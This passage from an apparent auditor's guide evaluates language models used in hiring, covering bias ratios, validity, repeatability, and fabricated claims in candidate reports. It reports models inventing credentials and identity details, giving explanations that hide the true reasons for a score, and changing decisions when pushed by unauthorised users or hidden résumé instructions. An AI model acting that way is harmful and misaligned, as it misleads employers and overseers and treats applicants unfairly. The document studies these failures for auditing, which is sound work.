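The best-known comparison of language models on real applicants comes from a vendor, Eightfold. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general-purpose models with Match Score, a model Eightfold built for hiring. All four authors work at Eightfold, and the data came from the company's own audit set.

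They took about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024, removed names and other personal details, and had every model rate the same text. They then split each model's ratings at their median, much as New York's formula does. The table shows the lowest impact ratio for each of some of the models.

| Model | By sex | By race | By race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
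| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Across the nine general models, the lowest ratio by race ranged from 0.640 to 0.809. The combined groups matter because a model can meet the four-fifths rule for sex and for race separately but not for the two together, as DeepSeek R1 does.

The candidates were real people with different qualifications, and the models never received their names, so the disparities could reflect differences in relevant experience, clues to race elsewhere in the résumé, or both. The data therefore can't establish Anzenberg and colleagues' conclusion that the disparities come from "inherent bias within the LLMs".

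For GPT-4o, the lowest ratio compares Native American candidates, 59.3% of whom passed, with Asian candidates, 76.6% of whom passed. A reader who assumes that it compares Black and White candidates could also be misled, because those groups passed at 65.9% and 68.5%, a ratio of 0.96. The median did not split every model's ratings in half, probably because many ratings were tied. About 68% of candidates passed under GPT-4o but only 52% to 56% under Llama 4 Maverick, so the models' ratios aren't strictly comparable.

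Eightfold also reports that Match Score was better than general models at predicting which candidates had got an interview, an offer or a job. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, it would rank the successful one higher about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best general models. But if the recruiters who made those decisions had seen Match Score's ratings, its accuracy would partly reflect its influence on them. The study is good evidence that general models of that generation could produce large disparities on real résumés without names. Because Eightfold sells Match Score, an employer choosing between products would need the same comparison from an independent source.

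### Finding the cause

We can't tell from the invented employer's ratio of 0.73 why group B did worse. The two explanations below fit the figures equally well. In both, recruiters have read the applications without seeing the scores and recorded who has the required payroll experience and spreadsheet skills.

| Explanation and group | Shortlisted among those who meet both | Shortlisted among the rest | Shortlisted overall |
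|---|---|---|---|
| Different qualifications: A | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 120 of 1,200 (10%) | 720 of 2,400 (30%) |
| Different qualifications: B | 240 of 480 (50%) | 112 of 1,120 (10%) | 352 of 1,600 (22%) |
| Different treatment: A | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 120 of 1,200 (10%) | 720 of 2,400 (30%) |
| Different treatment: B | 288 of 800 (36%) | 64 of 800 (8%) | 352 of 1,600 (22%) |

If the first explanation is right, fewer people in group B meet the requirements, and the tool passes equally qualified people at the same rate. The employer should then ask whether a payroll clerk really needs two years' experience, and whether its advertising reaches qualified people in group B. If the second is right, the tool disadvantages group B even among people who meet the requirements.

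Recruiters have to record applicants' qualifications themselves because the tool may have parsed them incorrectly. If the parser loses dates more often in the résumé layouts that group B uses, it will list experienced people as inexperienced, and a comparison based on its output will wrongly attribute the difference in selection rates to experience. Reading all 4,000 applications would be expensive, but a random sample from each group would be enough.

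The matched-application test helps narrow down the cause. In the invented employer's test, names made a difference of 0.79 percentage points, or at most about 1.5. If groups A and B were the White and Black applicants in that test, names could account for less than a fifth of the 8-point gap in the live pool.

The auditor can find the rest by scoring the stored applications again with one thing changed. Suppose removing the deduction for career gaps raises group B's selection rate from 22% to 28% and leaves group A's at 30%. The deduction would then account for three quarters of the disparity, and the employer could drop it or show why the job needs it. The auditor can do the same with corrected parser output, or with the college and hobbies removed.

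For pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well, because they had no measure of applicants' quality and could not see how the company had developed its models. They explain that adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation under US law, but it does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

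## Checking that scores follow qualifications

Bias tests compare how a tool treats different groups, so they can't show whether it scores qualified applicants higher. Suppose the invented employer replaced its tool with a random-number generator that passed 26.8% of applicants. Groups A and B would pass at about the same rate, and a name would make no difference beyond chance. But if 2,000 of the 4,000 applicants met the requirements, the generator would shortlist about 536 of them and 536 of the rest. The matched applications might hint at the problem, because 39% of the pairs would get different results, evenly split between the groups. If a tool gave everyone the same high score, no pairs would differ.

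An auditor therefore also has to test validity, the degree to which a score reflects the qualifications the job needs.

### High scores for the wrong applicants

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, calls this problem the "Illusion of Neutrality". Webster tested the free versions of eight chatbots in mid-2025, some in both a fast and a slow version. The test used three invented applicants: a strong candidate for finance director, a reasonable one for HR manager and a weak one for a senior job in fraud prevention. Three experienced recruiters ranked them in that order, with average scores of 76, 55 and 33 out of 100.

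The fast version of Grok gave all three nameless résumés 92 every time. Adding names to the finance and HR résumés didn't change their scores, so Grok would have passed a name test on those two jobs. Webster then sent résumés to the wrong jobs. For the HR job, Grok gave the HR résumé 92, the fraud résumé 92 and the finance résumé 89. The fast version of ChatGPT gave the same résumés 83, 61 and 24, in that order.

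Webster also wrote two résumés for a restaurant worker who wanted to be finance director. One was plain, and the other was full of financial terms and described a mentor who had once explained cost allocation on a napkin. Grok scored the plain version 15 and the other 92. The slow version of LeChat, Mistral's chatbot, scored them 10 and 89.5, while the fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both résumés low scores.

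Grok's score of 15 shows that it could reject an unsuitable applicant, but it rewarded financial vocabulary without financial experience, which applicants can easily exploit. These models are now old, and Webster used only a few résumés and one prompt, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. Any auditor can still repeat the test in an afternoon. Webster describes it as a minimum, and an employer also needs to know whether its tool detects when an applicant lacks just one requirement.

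### Building pairs with a known order

Castleman and colleagues developed a finer test. People can disagree about which of two different careers is better preparation for a job, so the researchers compared résumés in which one applicant had everything the other had and something more. For the payroll job, the test would work like this:

1. Write a résumé that meets the two requirements, two years of payroll work and good spreadsheet skills, and offers nothing extra.
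2. Make copies that differ by one qualification. One lacks the spreadsheet skills, another has only six months of payroll work, and a third adds a payroll certificate. Check that no evidence of a removed skill survives elsewhere, such as in the opening summary.
3. Shuffle the copies and ask payroll managers to rank them without seeing the tool's scores. Drop any pair whose order they dispute.
4. Score each copy several times in separate requests. The average should fall when a requirement is missing and rise with the certificate.

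Castleman and colleagues took 186 job adverts, mostly for technology and sales jobs, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write the résumés. They removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. Nine models then had to choose the better applicant in each pair or decline to choose. Of the 6,809 pairs, 2,361 had a better applicant and 4,448 had two equally qualified applicants.

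The table shows how often six of the models chose the better applicant. The first figure in each range is for résumés written by Claude and the second for those written by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
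| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The first column matters most to an employer, because many applicants for the same job differ only slightly.

For most models, about nine in ten errors were failures to choose between the applicants. Castleman and colleagues consider these errors safer than choosing the weaker applicant, since a person can then decide. That safeguard doesn't help the invented employer, whose tool has to give every applicant a score. If an applicant without spreadsheet skills gets the same 74 as one who has them, both go on the shortlist.

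Results on equally qualified pairs can also be misleading. For software engineering jobs, Llama 3.3 70B correctly declined to choose in 96% of these pairs, the third-best result. But it failed to choose the better applicant in at least half of the pairs that differed by one qualification. It looked impartial partly because it often declined to choose, so an auditor should always report the two results together.

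Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. In one pair, seven of eight models did not rate an applicant with a Harvard computer science degree above one who listed no education. The advert asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", which the second applicant may well have had. The researchers checked a sample of the résumés themselves, but cases like this are a good reason to have people who know the job confirm which applicant is better qualified.

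Accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on average for résumés adapted from those of real software engineers on Reddit, so the figures in the table are probably optimistic. The wording of the prompt usually mattered less. Castleman and colleagues reported a standard deviation of about 4% across three versions of the prompt, but one rewording cut Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 96% to 69%.

### The same résumés in different output formats

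Roy and colleagues used this method to compare output formats. For each of 14 jobs in India, in fields from software to medicine, they had GPT-5.6 write a résumé that met only the requirements. They then chose three required qualifications to remove and three preferred ones to add, and made a version for every combination of removals and every combination of additions. With the original, that gave 15 versions per job, or 210 résumés. Four open-weight models judged each résumé 20 times.

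Experts compared the original résumés with versions that differed by one qualification, and 79.6% of their 186 judgments matched the intended order. The researchers had highlighted the changes, which probably made agreement easier. An employer that required its tool to match the intended order on every pair would be setting a higher standard than the experts met.

The next table shows the percentage of the 14 jobs for which removing requirements lowered the result. For yes-or-no answers, a lower result means the model shortlisted the résumé less often over its 20 attempts.

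| Model | Yes or no, one removed | Yes or no, three removed | 0–100 score, one removed | 0–100 score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 36% | 86% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 86% | 79% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 14% | 79% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Scores did better than yes-or-no answers, but the comparison favors them because any drop in the average counts as a success, even a tenth of a point. A score that moved at random would drop about half the time. The results for three removed requirements are too consistent to be luck, but luck could explain some of the results for one.

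A model's scores can also follow qualifications while its yes-or-no decisions stay the same. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed and rose to 81.2 when three preferred ones were added. But when asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted every version every time. An employer with a cutoff of 70 would therefore reject the weakened résumé, while an employer that asked the same model for a yes or no would interview the applicant.

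This is why the cutoffs that best matched the models' own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73. Even these cutoffs did not reproduce the answers perfectly. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the yeses and the noes, ranged from 78% to 99%. A cutoff that matches a model's answers isn't necessarily right, since MiniMax-M3's answer was yes for an engineer who lacked three requirements. The invented employer should set its cutoff using résumés that payroll managers have judged.

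When scoring with rubrics, all four models reliably detected added qualifications, but the share of removed requirements they caught ranged from 26% (MiniMax-M3) to 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). Rubrics seem easier to check because they cover each qualification separately, but a recruiter who trusted MiniMax-M3's would miss most of the gaps.

When the models compared résumés, their preference for those shown later could outweigh qualifications. Two of the four models chose the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it was shown first.

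The researchers also estimated how much each qualification affected the score. Removing database experience from the software engineer's résumé lowered the score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B but only 4 with Nemotron-3-Ultra. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removing experience with automated testing, which the job also required, raised the score by 2 points.

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale for the freelance platform Malt, where they work. They combined 10,800 invented profiles with 16 project descriptions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score every match. A simple weighted sum of the freelancers' characteristics explained 90% of the variation in scores. The heaviest penalties were for too little experience and for having no previous projects on the platform. An employer might not want the second penalty, which would make it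 hard for newcomers to get started. The invented employer could estimate its tool's weights the same way and ask payroll managers whether those weights make sense.

### Scoring the same application twice

A valid tool must also be repeatable, giving the same application about the same score each time. Webster submitted the nameless HR résumé to the slow version of ChatGPT six times. The scores averaged 68.0, with a standard deviation of 4.0. If such scores follow a bell curve, an applicant with that résumé would reach a cutoff of 70 about 31% of the time. The fast version averaged 83.3, so the applicant's chances would also depend on which version the recruiter used.

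Vendors often summarise repeatability with an intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between applicants with the differences between runs. A value of 1 is perfect, but the figure can be misleading. Webster rated the slow version of Gemini "excellent" at 0.95, although its scores for the weak fraud résumé had a standard deviation of 9.8. Grok's figure was a "poor" 0.08 because it gave almost everyone 92, so its scores hardly differed between applicants. Webster attributes this result to instability, but Grok gave the nameless résumés identical scores in every run.

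*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) reports correlations from 0.16 to 0.85 for models rating interview answers. In that study, 77% of all ratings were "Leaning Hire", which would lower the correlation even for a model whose ratings rarely changed between runs. Correlation can also be high when scores often differ between runs. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), a study of graded answers, one model's averaged scores had a correlation of 0.992, yet two runs gave exactly the same score only 72% of the time.

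An employer with a cutoff needs a more direct measure, the number of applicants whose result would change if the tool ran again. Where applicants are spread evenly around the cutoff, this is approximately:

changed results = applicants per point × average difference between two runs

The hypothetical employer has about 80 applicants at each score near 70. If an applicant's scores on two runs differ by 2 points on average, a second run would change the result for about 160 people, or 4% of all applicants. About 80 would lose their place on the shortlist and about 80 others would gain one. An applicant whose scores average 69 would make the shortlist about 29% of the time, and one whose scores average 67 would make it about 5% of the time.

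Exam grading shows a similar pattern. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model marked 435 exam papers four times. The average mark hardly changed between runs, but 23 papers (5.3%) passed in some runs and failed in others. Those papers averaged 19.88 out of 40, close to the pass mark of 20.

Some tools give much steadier scores. When Hoffmann and colleagues scored their 172,800 matches three times, only 2.48% of the matches varied in score, and none by more than 1 point out of 10. That is equivalent to 10 points on a 0–100 scale, so a rare change could still move an applicant well past a cutoff.

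Scores can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, partly because of tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary. It also warns that some systems store answers and reuse them for identical requests, which makes a tool look perfectly repeatable. The auditor should ask the provider to switch this off during the test.

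The invented employer could average four runs per applicant. If the runs vary independently, this would halve the typical difference to 1 point and the number of changed results to 80. Or recruiters could read every application that scores from 67 to 69. That would add about 240 applications a year, or 20 hours' work at five minutes each. Neither step would correct a score that is consistently wrong.

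### The same facts in different words

Averaging repeated scores doesn't help an applicant who loses points because of how the résumé is written. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five ways. The original used bullet points, and the other four were a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one in polished AI prose and one with layout errors typical of parsers. An automatic check excluded versions that changed the facts.

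The best of the six small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate a higher score in 78% of pairs, but changing the presentation altered the outcome of 30% of its comparisons. That figure includes ties that became preferences, and about a fifth of the comparisons were between candidates of the same level, where a small change in score could reverse the order. A tool can also be stable without being useful. A simple keyword-matching program changed only 4% of its outcomes, but it put the stronger candidate ahead just 49% of the time.

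In a separate breakdown for another model, Qwen2.5 7B, layout errors changed the most outcomes (47%). Larger, newer models may handle layout better, and the hypothetical employer can test this by running its payroll résumés through the whole system in several common layouts.

### Qualifications and job performance

All these tests treat the advert's requirements as the right measure of an applicant. A tool could apply them perfectly and still choose poor payroll clerks if two years' experience doesn't make people better at the job, or if applicants exaggerate their experience. Castleman and colleagues call their accuracy measure "criterion validity", a term psychologists often use for how well a test predicts an outcome such as job performance. Neither their experiment nor the one by Roy and colleagues measured job performance.

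Agreement with recruiters doesn't show that a tool's scores follow qualifications, because recruiters can be biased or wrong. They can also disagree with each other. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) used three language models to simulate this disagreement, and the models reached different final judgments on 39% of résumés. A tool's agreement rate can therefore depend heavily on which judge the auditor picks.

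The direct test is to compare applicants' scores with their later work, such as how many payroll errors they make in their first year. The main obstacle, Castleman and colleagues explain, is that an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. They cite a review of 18 companies selling algorithmic hiring assessments, only one of which had published a validation study.

Comparing scores with job performance is harder when an employer hires few people. Suppose the invented employer hires 12 clerks a year. It would need about 85 hires, or seven years of hiring, to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between score and performance, and the provider would probably have changed the model by then. Everyone hired would also have scored at least 70, which usually makes a correlation harder to detect. A provider with many similar customers could combine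 their results. Meanwhile, the employer could interview 20 randomly chosen applicants who meet the requirements but scored below 70, mixed in with shortlisted applicants, without telling the interviewers the scores. This would show how well the tool predicts interview results, but the employer would have to hire some of the lower-scoring applicants to learn how well they do the job.

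## Finding invented qualifications in candidate reports

A tool can rank applicants correctly and still give recruiters false information about them. Recruiters at the fictional employer don't have to open the résumés, so they could easily miss an invented certificate in a suitability report.

### Why a model fills gaps

A language model generates likely words, and "certified" is a likely word in a paragraph about a suitable payroll clerk, especially if the job advert mentions a certificate. The tool does not check whether the applicant claimed a certificate unless the provider adds a separate step to do so.

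Questions about fit leave more room for guessing than questions about facts. Price and Cote, in *Document Analysis with LLMs*, gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the résumés of five invented software developers and asked it 30 questions, 30 times each. Half the questions had a definite answer, such as who had the most machine-learning experience, and the model got 448 of those 450 attempts right. The other half were open, and it consistently named the same person for only three. When asked who would handle high-pressure situations best, which none of the résumés really answered, the model named each of the five people at least once.

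The model declined to answer an open question in only 28 of 450 attempts, and 23 of those refusals were on the question of whom to hire. Price and Cote didn't count invented facts, and the model is old. But their results suggest that a model will usually give an answer about fit even when the résumé doesn't contain one.

A model can invent a qualification by copying a detail from the job advert. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had models rewrite 25 invented résumés to suit job adverts. In one test, an applicant had used Amazon's cloud services, and the model replaced them with Microsoft's. Without safeguards, cloud services borrowed from the adverts made up 79% to 89% of the errors the researchers detected. The setup inflates that share, because they wrote adverts to provoke such errors and searched for them with a list of 257 services. The equivalent error for a payroll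 clerk would be crediting the applicant with payroll software named only in the advert.

### Five kinds of error

These examples come from the hypothetical payroll applicant.

| Error | Résumé | Report | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented credential | "Evening course in payroll, 2023" | Holds a payroll certificate | Anyone who loses an interview to this applicant; the applicant, if the employer asks to see the certificate |
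| Inflated skill | "Helped prepare monthly payroll" | Ran the monthly payroll | Better-qualified rivals; the employer, if it hires someone who can't do the work |
| Dropped qualifier | "Basic Spanish" | Speaks Spanish | Rivals who really speak Spanish; the applicant, if the interviewer switches to Spanish |
| Omitted qualification | "Advanced Excel" | No mention of spreadsheets | The applicant |
| Reason that doesn't match the score | Two years of payroll work, as the advert requires | "Limited payroll experience", when the name lowered the score | The applicant, who can't challenge the real reason |

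If a report lists a certificate the applicant never claimed, it helps the applicant at first, but the interviewer may later think the applicant lied, even though the applicant never saw the report. It is easy to miss when a report leaves out a qualifier such as "basic", because all the remaining words are in the résumé.

A summary has to leave things out, so an auditor should count an omission only if the advert requires or prefers the missing qualification. A sample of shortlisted applicants will probably contain too few of these omissions. If the model also overlooked an applicant's Excel skills when scoring, the applicant may have scored below 70 and not been shortlisted. Castleman and colleagues found that models can overlook even an added degree. The auditor should therefore have the tool write reports on some rejected applicants as well.

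Webster points out that a model may also ignore the job description's requirements and write a favourable evaluation of an unqualified person.

### Checking a report claim by claim

The method that AIDX used on JobStreet's explanations also works here, with some additions.

1. List every claim in the résumé, one fact per line, and keep the qualifiers. "Helped prepare monthly payroll for 40 staff" gives three entries: the task, the applicant's part in it and the number of staff. Work from the original file, because the parser's version may already contain mistakes.
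2. List plausible things that the résumé doesn't contain. For this applicant, they include a payroll certificate, named payroll software, experience of managing people and fluent Spanish.
3. Split the report into separate claims. "A certified payroll clerk who speaks Spanish" contains three.
4. Match the claims in both directions. Mark each claim in the report as supported, altered or unsupported, then go through the résumé for relevant qualifications that the report omits.
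5. Have a person or a second model judge the matches. The second model should come from a different company, because models tend to favour text from their own family.
6. Compare the judge's verdicts with people's verdicts on a sample.

The auditor needs a rule for borderline cases before starting. For example, "detail-oriented" may have no support in the résumé, but it isn't a qualification that anyone could check. The hypothetical employer counts an invented qualification as material if the job advert requires or prefers it.

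Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, made both kinds of list for ten invented résumés and used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. To validate the judge, Takano read 20 of the texts without seeing its verdicts. Takano and the model agreed on whether 17 of them contained any unsupported claim. Takano then checked the other three against the original résumés. Takano had missed one problem, and the model had missed one and raised one false alarm, so the model was right on 18 of the 20.

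That is a good result, but the test was too small to give a precise false-alarm rate. Only four of the 20 texts were free of unsupported claims, and the judge wrongly flagged one of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 70%. This rate matters to employers because most of their reports will probably be free of invented qualifications.

### The invented employer's 300 reports

The auditor's staff check 300 randomly chosen reports by hand and find a material invented qualification in 15, or 5%. The Wilson interval, which suits rare events better than the usual formula, shows how far chance could have moved that figure. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of reports and *z* as 1.96 for 95% confidence:

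interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from about 3.1% to 8.1%. At 1,072 reports a year, that means 33 to 87 reports with a material invention, with a best estimate of 54. The tool fails because the pass mark was no invented qualifications.

The check takes ten minutes a report, or 50 hours in total, and the employer would like a model to do it next time. To validate the model, the auditor gives it 100 reports with one invented qualification added to each and 100 reports that people have found to be clean. The model detects 90 of the inventions and wrongly flags 4 of the clean reports.

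Even with those good figures, many of the judge's flags would be wrong, because clean reports greatly outnumber bad ones in practice. Among the original 300, it would catch 13 or 14 of the 15 bad reports and wrongly flag about 11 of the 285 others. Nearly half of its 25 or so flags would be mistakes, and an auditor who simply counted flags would report a rate of about 8% instead of 5%. A person should therefore check every flagged report and a random sample of the rest. The seeded errors should include subtle ones, such as dropped qualifiers, or the test will overstate the judge's accuracy.

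### Takano's experiment

Takano tested how well a strict prompt and a human reviewer prevent invented claims. The task was to improve a résumé to suit a job advert, the first step in a process that then wrote interview questions and feedback. Takano paired each of ten résumés with two adverts, one close to the applicant's background and one further from it. Each advert contained a trap, a plausible requirement that the applicant didn't meet.

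Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed every pair three times in each of three setups, for 180 runs in total. The first setup used an ordinary prompt, with no instruction for or against inventing claims. The second added strict rules against unsupported additions, upgraded qualifiers and reinterpreted experience. The third used the ordinary prompt, and a reviewer then corrected the text using the list of true claims.

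With the ordinary prompt, 58 of 60 texts (96.7%) contained at least one unsupported claim, and the texts averaged 6.80 problems each. The résumés had no names, for privacy, and the model made up identity details in six texts. An employer that removes names before scoring should check its reports for invented identity details.

The strict prompt cut the average to 0.92 problems per text, but 50.0% of the texts still had at least one. It lowered the rate for 15 of the 20 résumé-advert pairs and raised it for none. The texts kept 99.2% of the original claims, so the model did not achieve this by leaving things out.

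The human check cut the average from 6.88 to 2.82, but 75.0% of the texts still had a problem afterwards. The reviewer did better on some types of error than others.

| Type of problem | Before the human check | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity details | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Something on the list of absent items | 47 | 14 | 70.2% |
| Altered claim, such as a bigger role | 94 | 34 | 63.8% |
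| Dropped qualifier | 22 | 10 | 54.5% |
| Other new unsupported claim | 244 | 111 | 54.5% |

The data don't support Takano's argument that the human check, unlike any of the prompts, nearly guarantees that the worst errors won't occur. Neither the reviewed texts nor those written under the strict prompt contained invented identities. The reviewer did slightly better on the traps, where one text in 57 still implied that the applicant met the requirement, compared with three in 57 under the strict prompt. The strict prompt led to fewer problems overall. The obvious next step is to use both together, which Takano has not yet tested.

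A newer model, Claude Fable 5, did only slightly better with the ordinary prompt. It made unsupported claims in 18 of 20 texts (90%), with an average of 4.65 problems. It invented no identities and failed on fewer of the traps.

These rates don't apply to recruiters' reports, because a request to improve a résumé for a particular job encourages embellishment, while a suitability report is supposed to assess the applicant. Takano also counted any unsupported claim, including a slightly grander job title, so the 96.7% is not comparable with the 5% for the invented employer.

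The evidence on human review is weaker still, because it comes from one reviewer, the author Takano. He or she had designed the test, followed a written checking order and had a list of every true claim. A busy recruiter has none of these advantages. On the other hand, one of the 60 texts was never reviewed but stayed in the results, so they slightly understate what the check can do.

Many applicants use AI to rewrite their résumés, so a résumé may already contain an invented claim when the employer's tool reads it. A report that repeats the claim will pass a claim-by-claim check against the résumé. Only an interview, a reference or the certificate itself can show that the claim is false. Career changers may be especially exposed, since the résumés in Takano's experiment that combined two specialties had 29% more problems per text than the others.

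### Evidence on recruiters' reports

There is little direct evidence on reports written for recruiters. Webster wrote in 2025 that this kind of failure "has not been systematically audited". In the closest study since then, Nghiem and colleagues told models to act as hiring assistants and summarize each applicant in four sentences. Three sentences had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant fitted the job. They also told the models not to add unsupported qualifications.

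An automatic checker found that the résumés supported most of the factual sentences, with the strongest support for the first sentence and the weakest for the third. One of the researchers then reviewed 50 third sentences that the checker had flagged as doubtful, and judged 40 to be fair paraphrases, 7 to be mild exaggerations, and only 3 (6%) to contain a real invention.

That 6% is a share of flagged sentences, not of all reports. Nobody checked the unflagged sentences by hand, so the study can't show how many inventions the checker missed. The study also didn't look for false facts in the sentence about the candidate's fit, although guessing seems most likely in response to an open question like that. The four models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, are old, and the résumés consisted largely of job histories with standard task descriptions. Real résumés contain more certificates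 and skill levels that a model could get wrong.

The study also shows that a judge's overall agreement rate isn't enough to tell how well it finds inventions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the same 50 sentences, and each agreed with the human on 90%, but GPT-5 found four real inventions and Claude found one. Most sentences were harmless paraphrases, so a judge could miss most of the inventions and still have a high agreement rate.

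The fit sentence can mislead even when it states nothing false. When one applicant for a chief executive's job was given an Asian woman's name, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff". When the same applicant was given a Black man's name, it wrote of "staff management". The first phrase suggests that the applicant could do the work, while the second suggests experience doing it.

Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate applicants' fit from 1 to 10 using summaries written by another model, Gemma. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the summary's sentence on fit, its ratings of the same applicant under eight names differed by at least 2 points in 14.0% of cases. The figure was 5.9% when it also saw the factual sentences, and 5.4% when it read the résumé. Recruiters may not react as a model does, but the result is a good reason to show them the facts beside the judgment of fit.

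### Reasons that do not match the score

A report can be accurate in every detail and still not show the reason for a score. Suppose the tool gives the same applicant 74 under one name and 64 under another. One report describes "a solid two years in payroll" and the other "only two years in payroll". Both statements are true, so a claim-by-claim check would pass them.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. It didn't mention religion in either answer.

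The researchers also tested seven models on 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. They changed one detail at a time and checked whether it appeared as a reason in the model's explanation. In some models, details such as gender or a name associated with a racial group shifted interview rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points, but were usually missing from the explanations. The study could count a detail as unmentioned even if it was cited in up to 30% of the answers where the decision changed.

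Claude 4 Sonnet also left race and sex out of its reasoning in the hiring experiment from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Karvonen and Marks searched other models' explanations and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or sex.

Roy and colleagues tested how models' justifications change when someone pushes for a different decision. They gave four models requests from users without permission to change the result, and résumés with hidden instructions. The decision changed in 93 of 2,191 comparisons, and every time the justification had a new fault. For example, a model changed a qualification from "not met" to "met" although the résumé was the same. Finding a fault in all 93 cases is less striking than it looks, because when the decision changes and the evidence doesn't, either the assessment must change without grounds or the reasons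 will no longer fit the decision. New faults also appeared in 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same, so checking decisions alone would miss a few.

Most of this evidence concerns short explanations attached to a decision, not full reports for recruiters, but it is enough to show that an auditor can't find bias by reading the model's reasons. Requiring the model to explain itself doesn't reliably remove bias either. Karvonen and Marks found that step-by-step reasoning removed a racial gap in one setting but not in another, and Tan and colleagues found across 18 models that asking for a short rationale tended to increase bias.

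The auditor can test the invented employer's reports in three ways:

- Compare the reports on matched applications, and look for the same fact described as a strength in one and a weakness in the other.
- Remove the stated reason from the résumé and score it again. If the report attributes a high score to Excel skills, the score should drop without them.
- Have the model write two reports on the same résumé, telling it that the score was 55 for one and 85 for the other. The overall verdict may change, but the qualifications should not.

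### Remedies

A strict prompt takes almost no effort to add, and every employer should start with one. Takano's results show it may not be enough. Indukuri and Agrawal detected no errors when they used only a strict prompt, but they tested this with one model at a temperature of zero. Their check for fabrication compared only company names and job titles, so it would have missed an invented certificate.

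They built further safeguards, including a rule that restores the original text if new cloud services appear. The test for borrowed services used the same code as that rule, so a perfect result was guaranteed. A separate test looked for technologies that didn't exist when the applicant held the job. At the highest temperature, the full set of safeguards only halved these errors, from 8 to 4.

Requiring the tool to quote the résumé for each claim is a promising remedy. Software can detect made-up quotations by checking whether the quoted words appear in the résumé, and the recruiter can compare each claim with its source without searching the whole document. LinkedIn's tool similarly cites where the evidence for each qualification appears, but ZenML's account of it gives no error rate.

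An exact quotation from an application may not support the claim it's attached to. The model could quote "Evening course in payroll, 2023" as evidence of a certificate, and the software would find an exact match. The model could also quote "Spanish" and leave out "Basic", so employers should require it to quote the whole line. Quotations don't help find omitted qualifications or show whether the quoted fact affected the score. It's unproven whether requiring quotations reduces errors in hiring reports, so an employer that does this should measure the error rate before and after.

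To catch omissions, the prompt can include a separate question about each requirement and allow "not stated" as an answer. This replaces part of the open question about fit with factual questions of the kind Price and Cote's model answered well, although models vary widely in how reliably they detect a missing requirement. A word search can also find terms, such as "certified" or the name of a payroll program, that appear in the report but not in the résumé. A person should review these cases.

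Having the model write each report twice may show which ones need attention. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiment, 72% to 88% of the cases where a name change greatly altered the fit sentence were also unstable when the name stayed the same. A second run flagged most of the fragile cases without any information about race or sex. The experiment tested wording, but a second run might also catch invented facts that appear in only one version. It would not catch a certificate that the model invents every time.

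The invented employer could combine the strict prompt, whole-line quotations and separate questions, then repeat the check. It should draw 300 new reports, because it will have designed the fixes around the errors in the first 300.

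## Testing whether reviewers catch the tool's errors

Strict prompts and quotations can reduce the errors in suitability reports, but the invented employer still depends on its recruiters to catch the rest. Other employers also rely on human review. A University of Washington article mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without it, and EU law requires human oversight of these tools. But reviewers can miss errors, so an auditor needs to test the recruiters as well as the software.

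### Why reviewers accept mistakes

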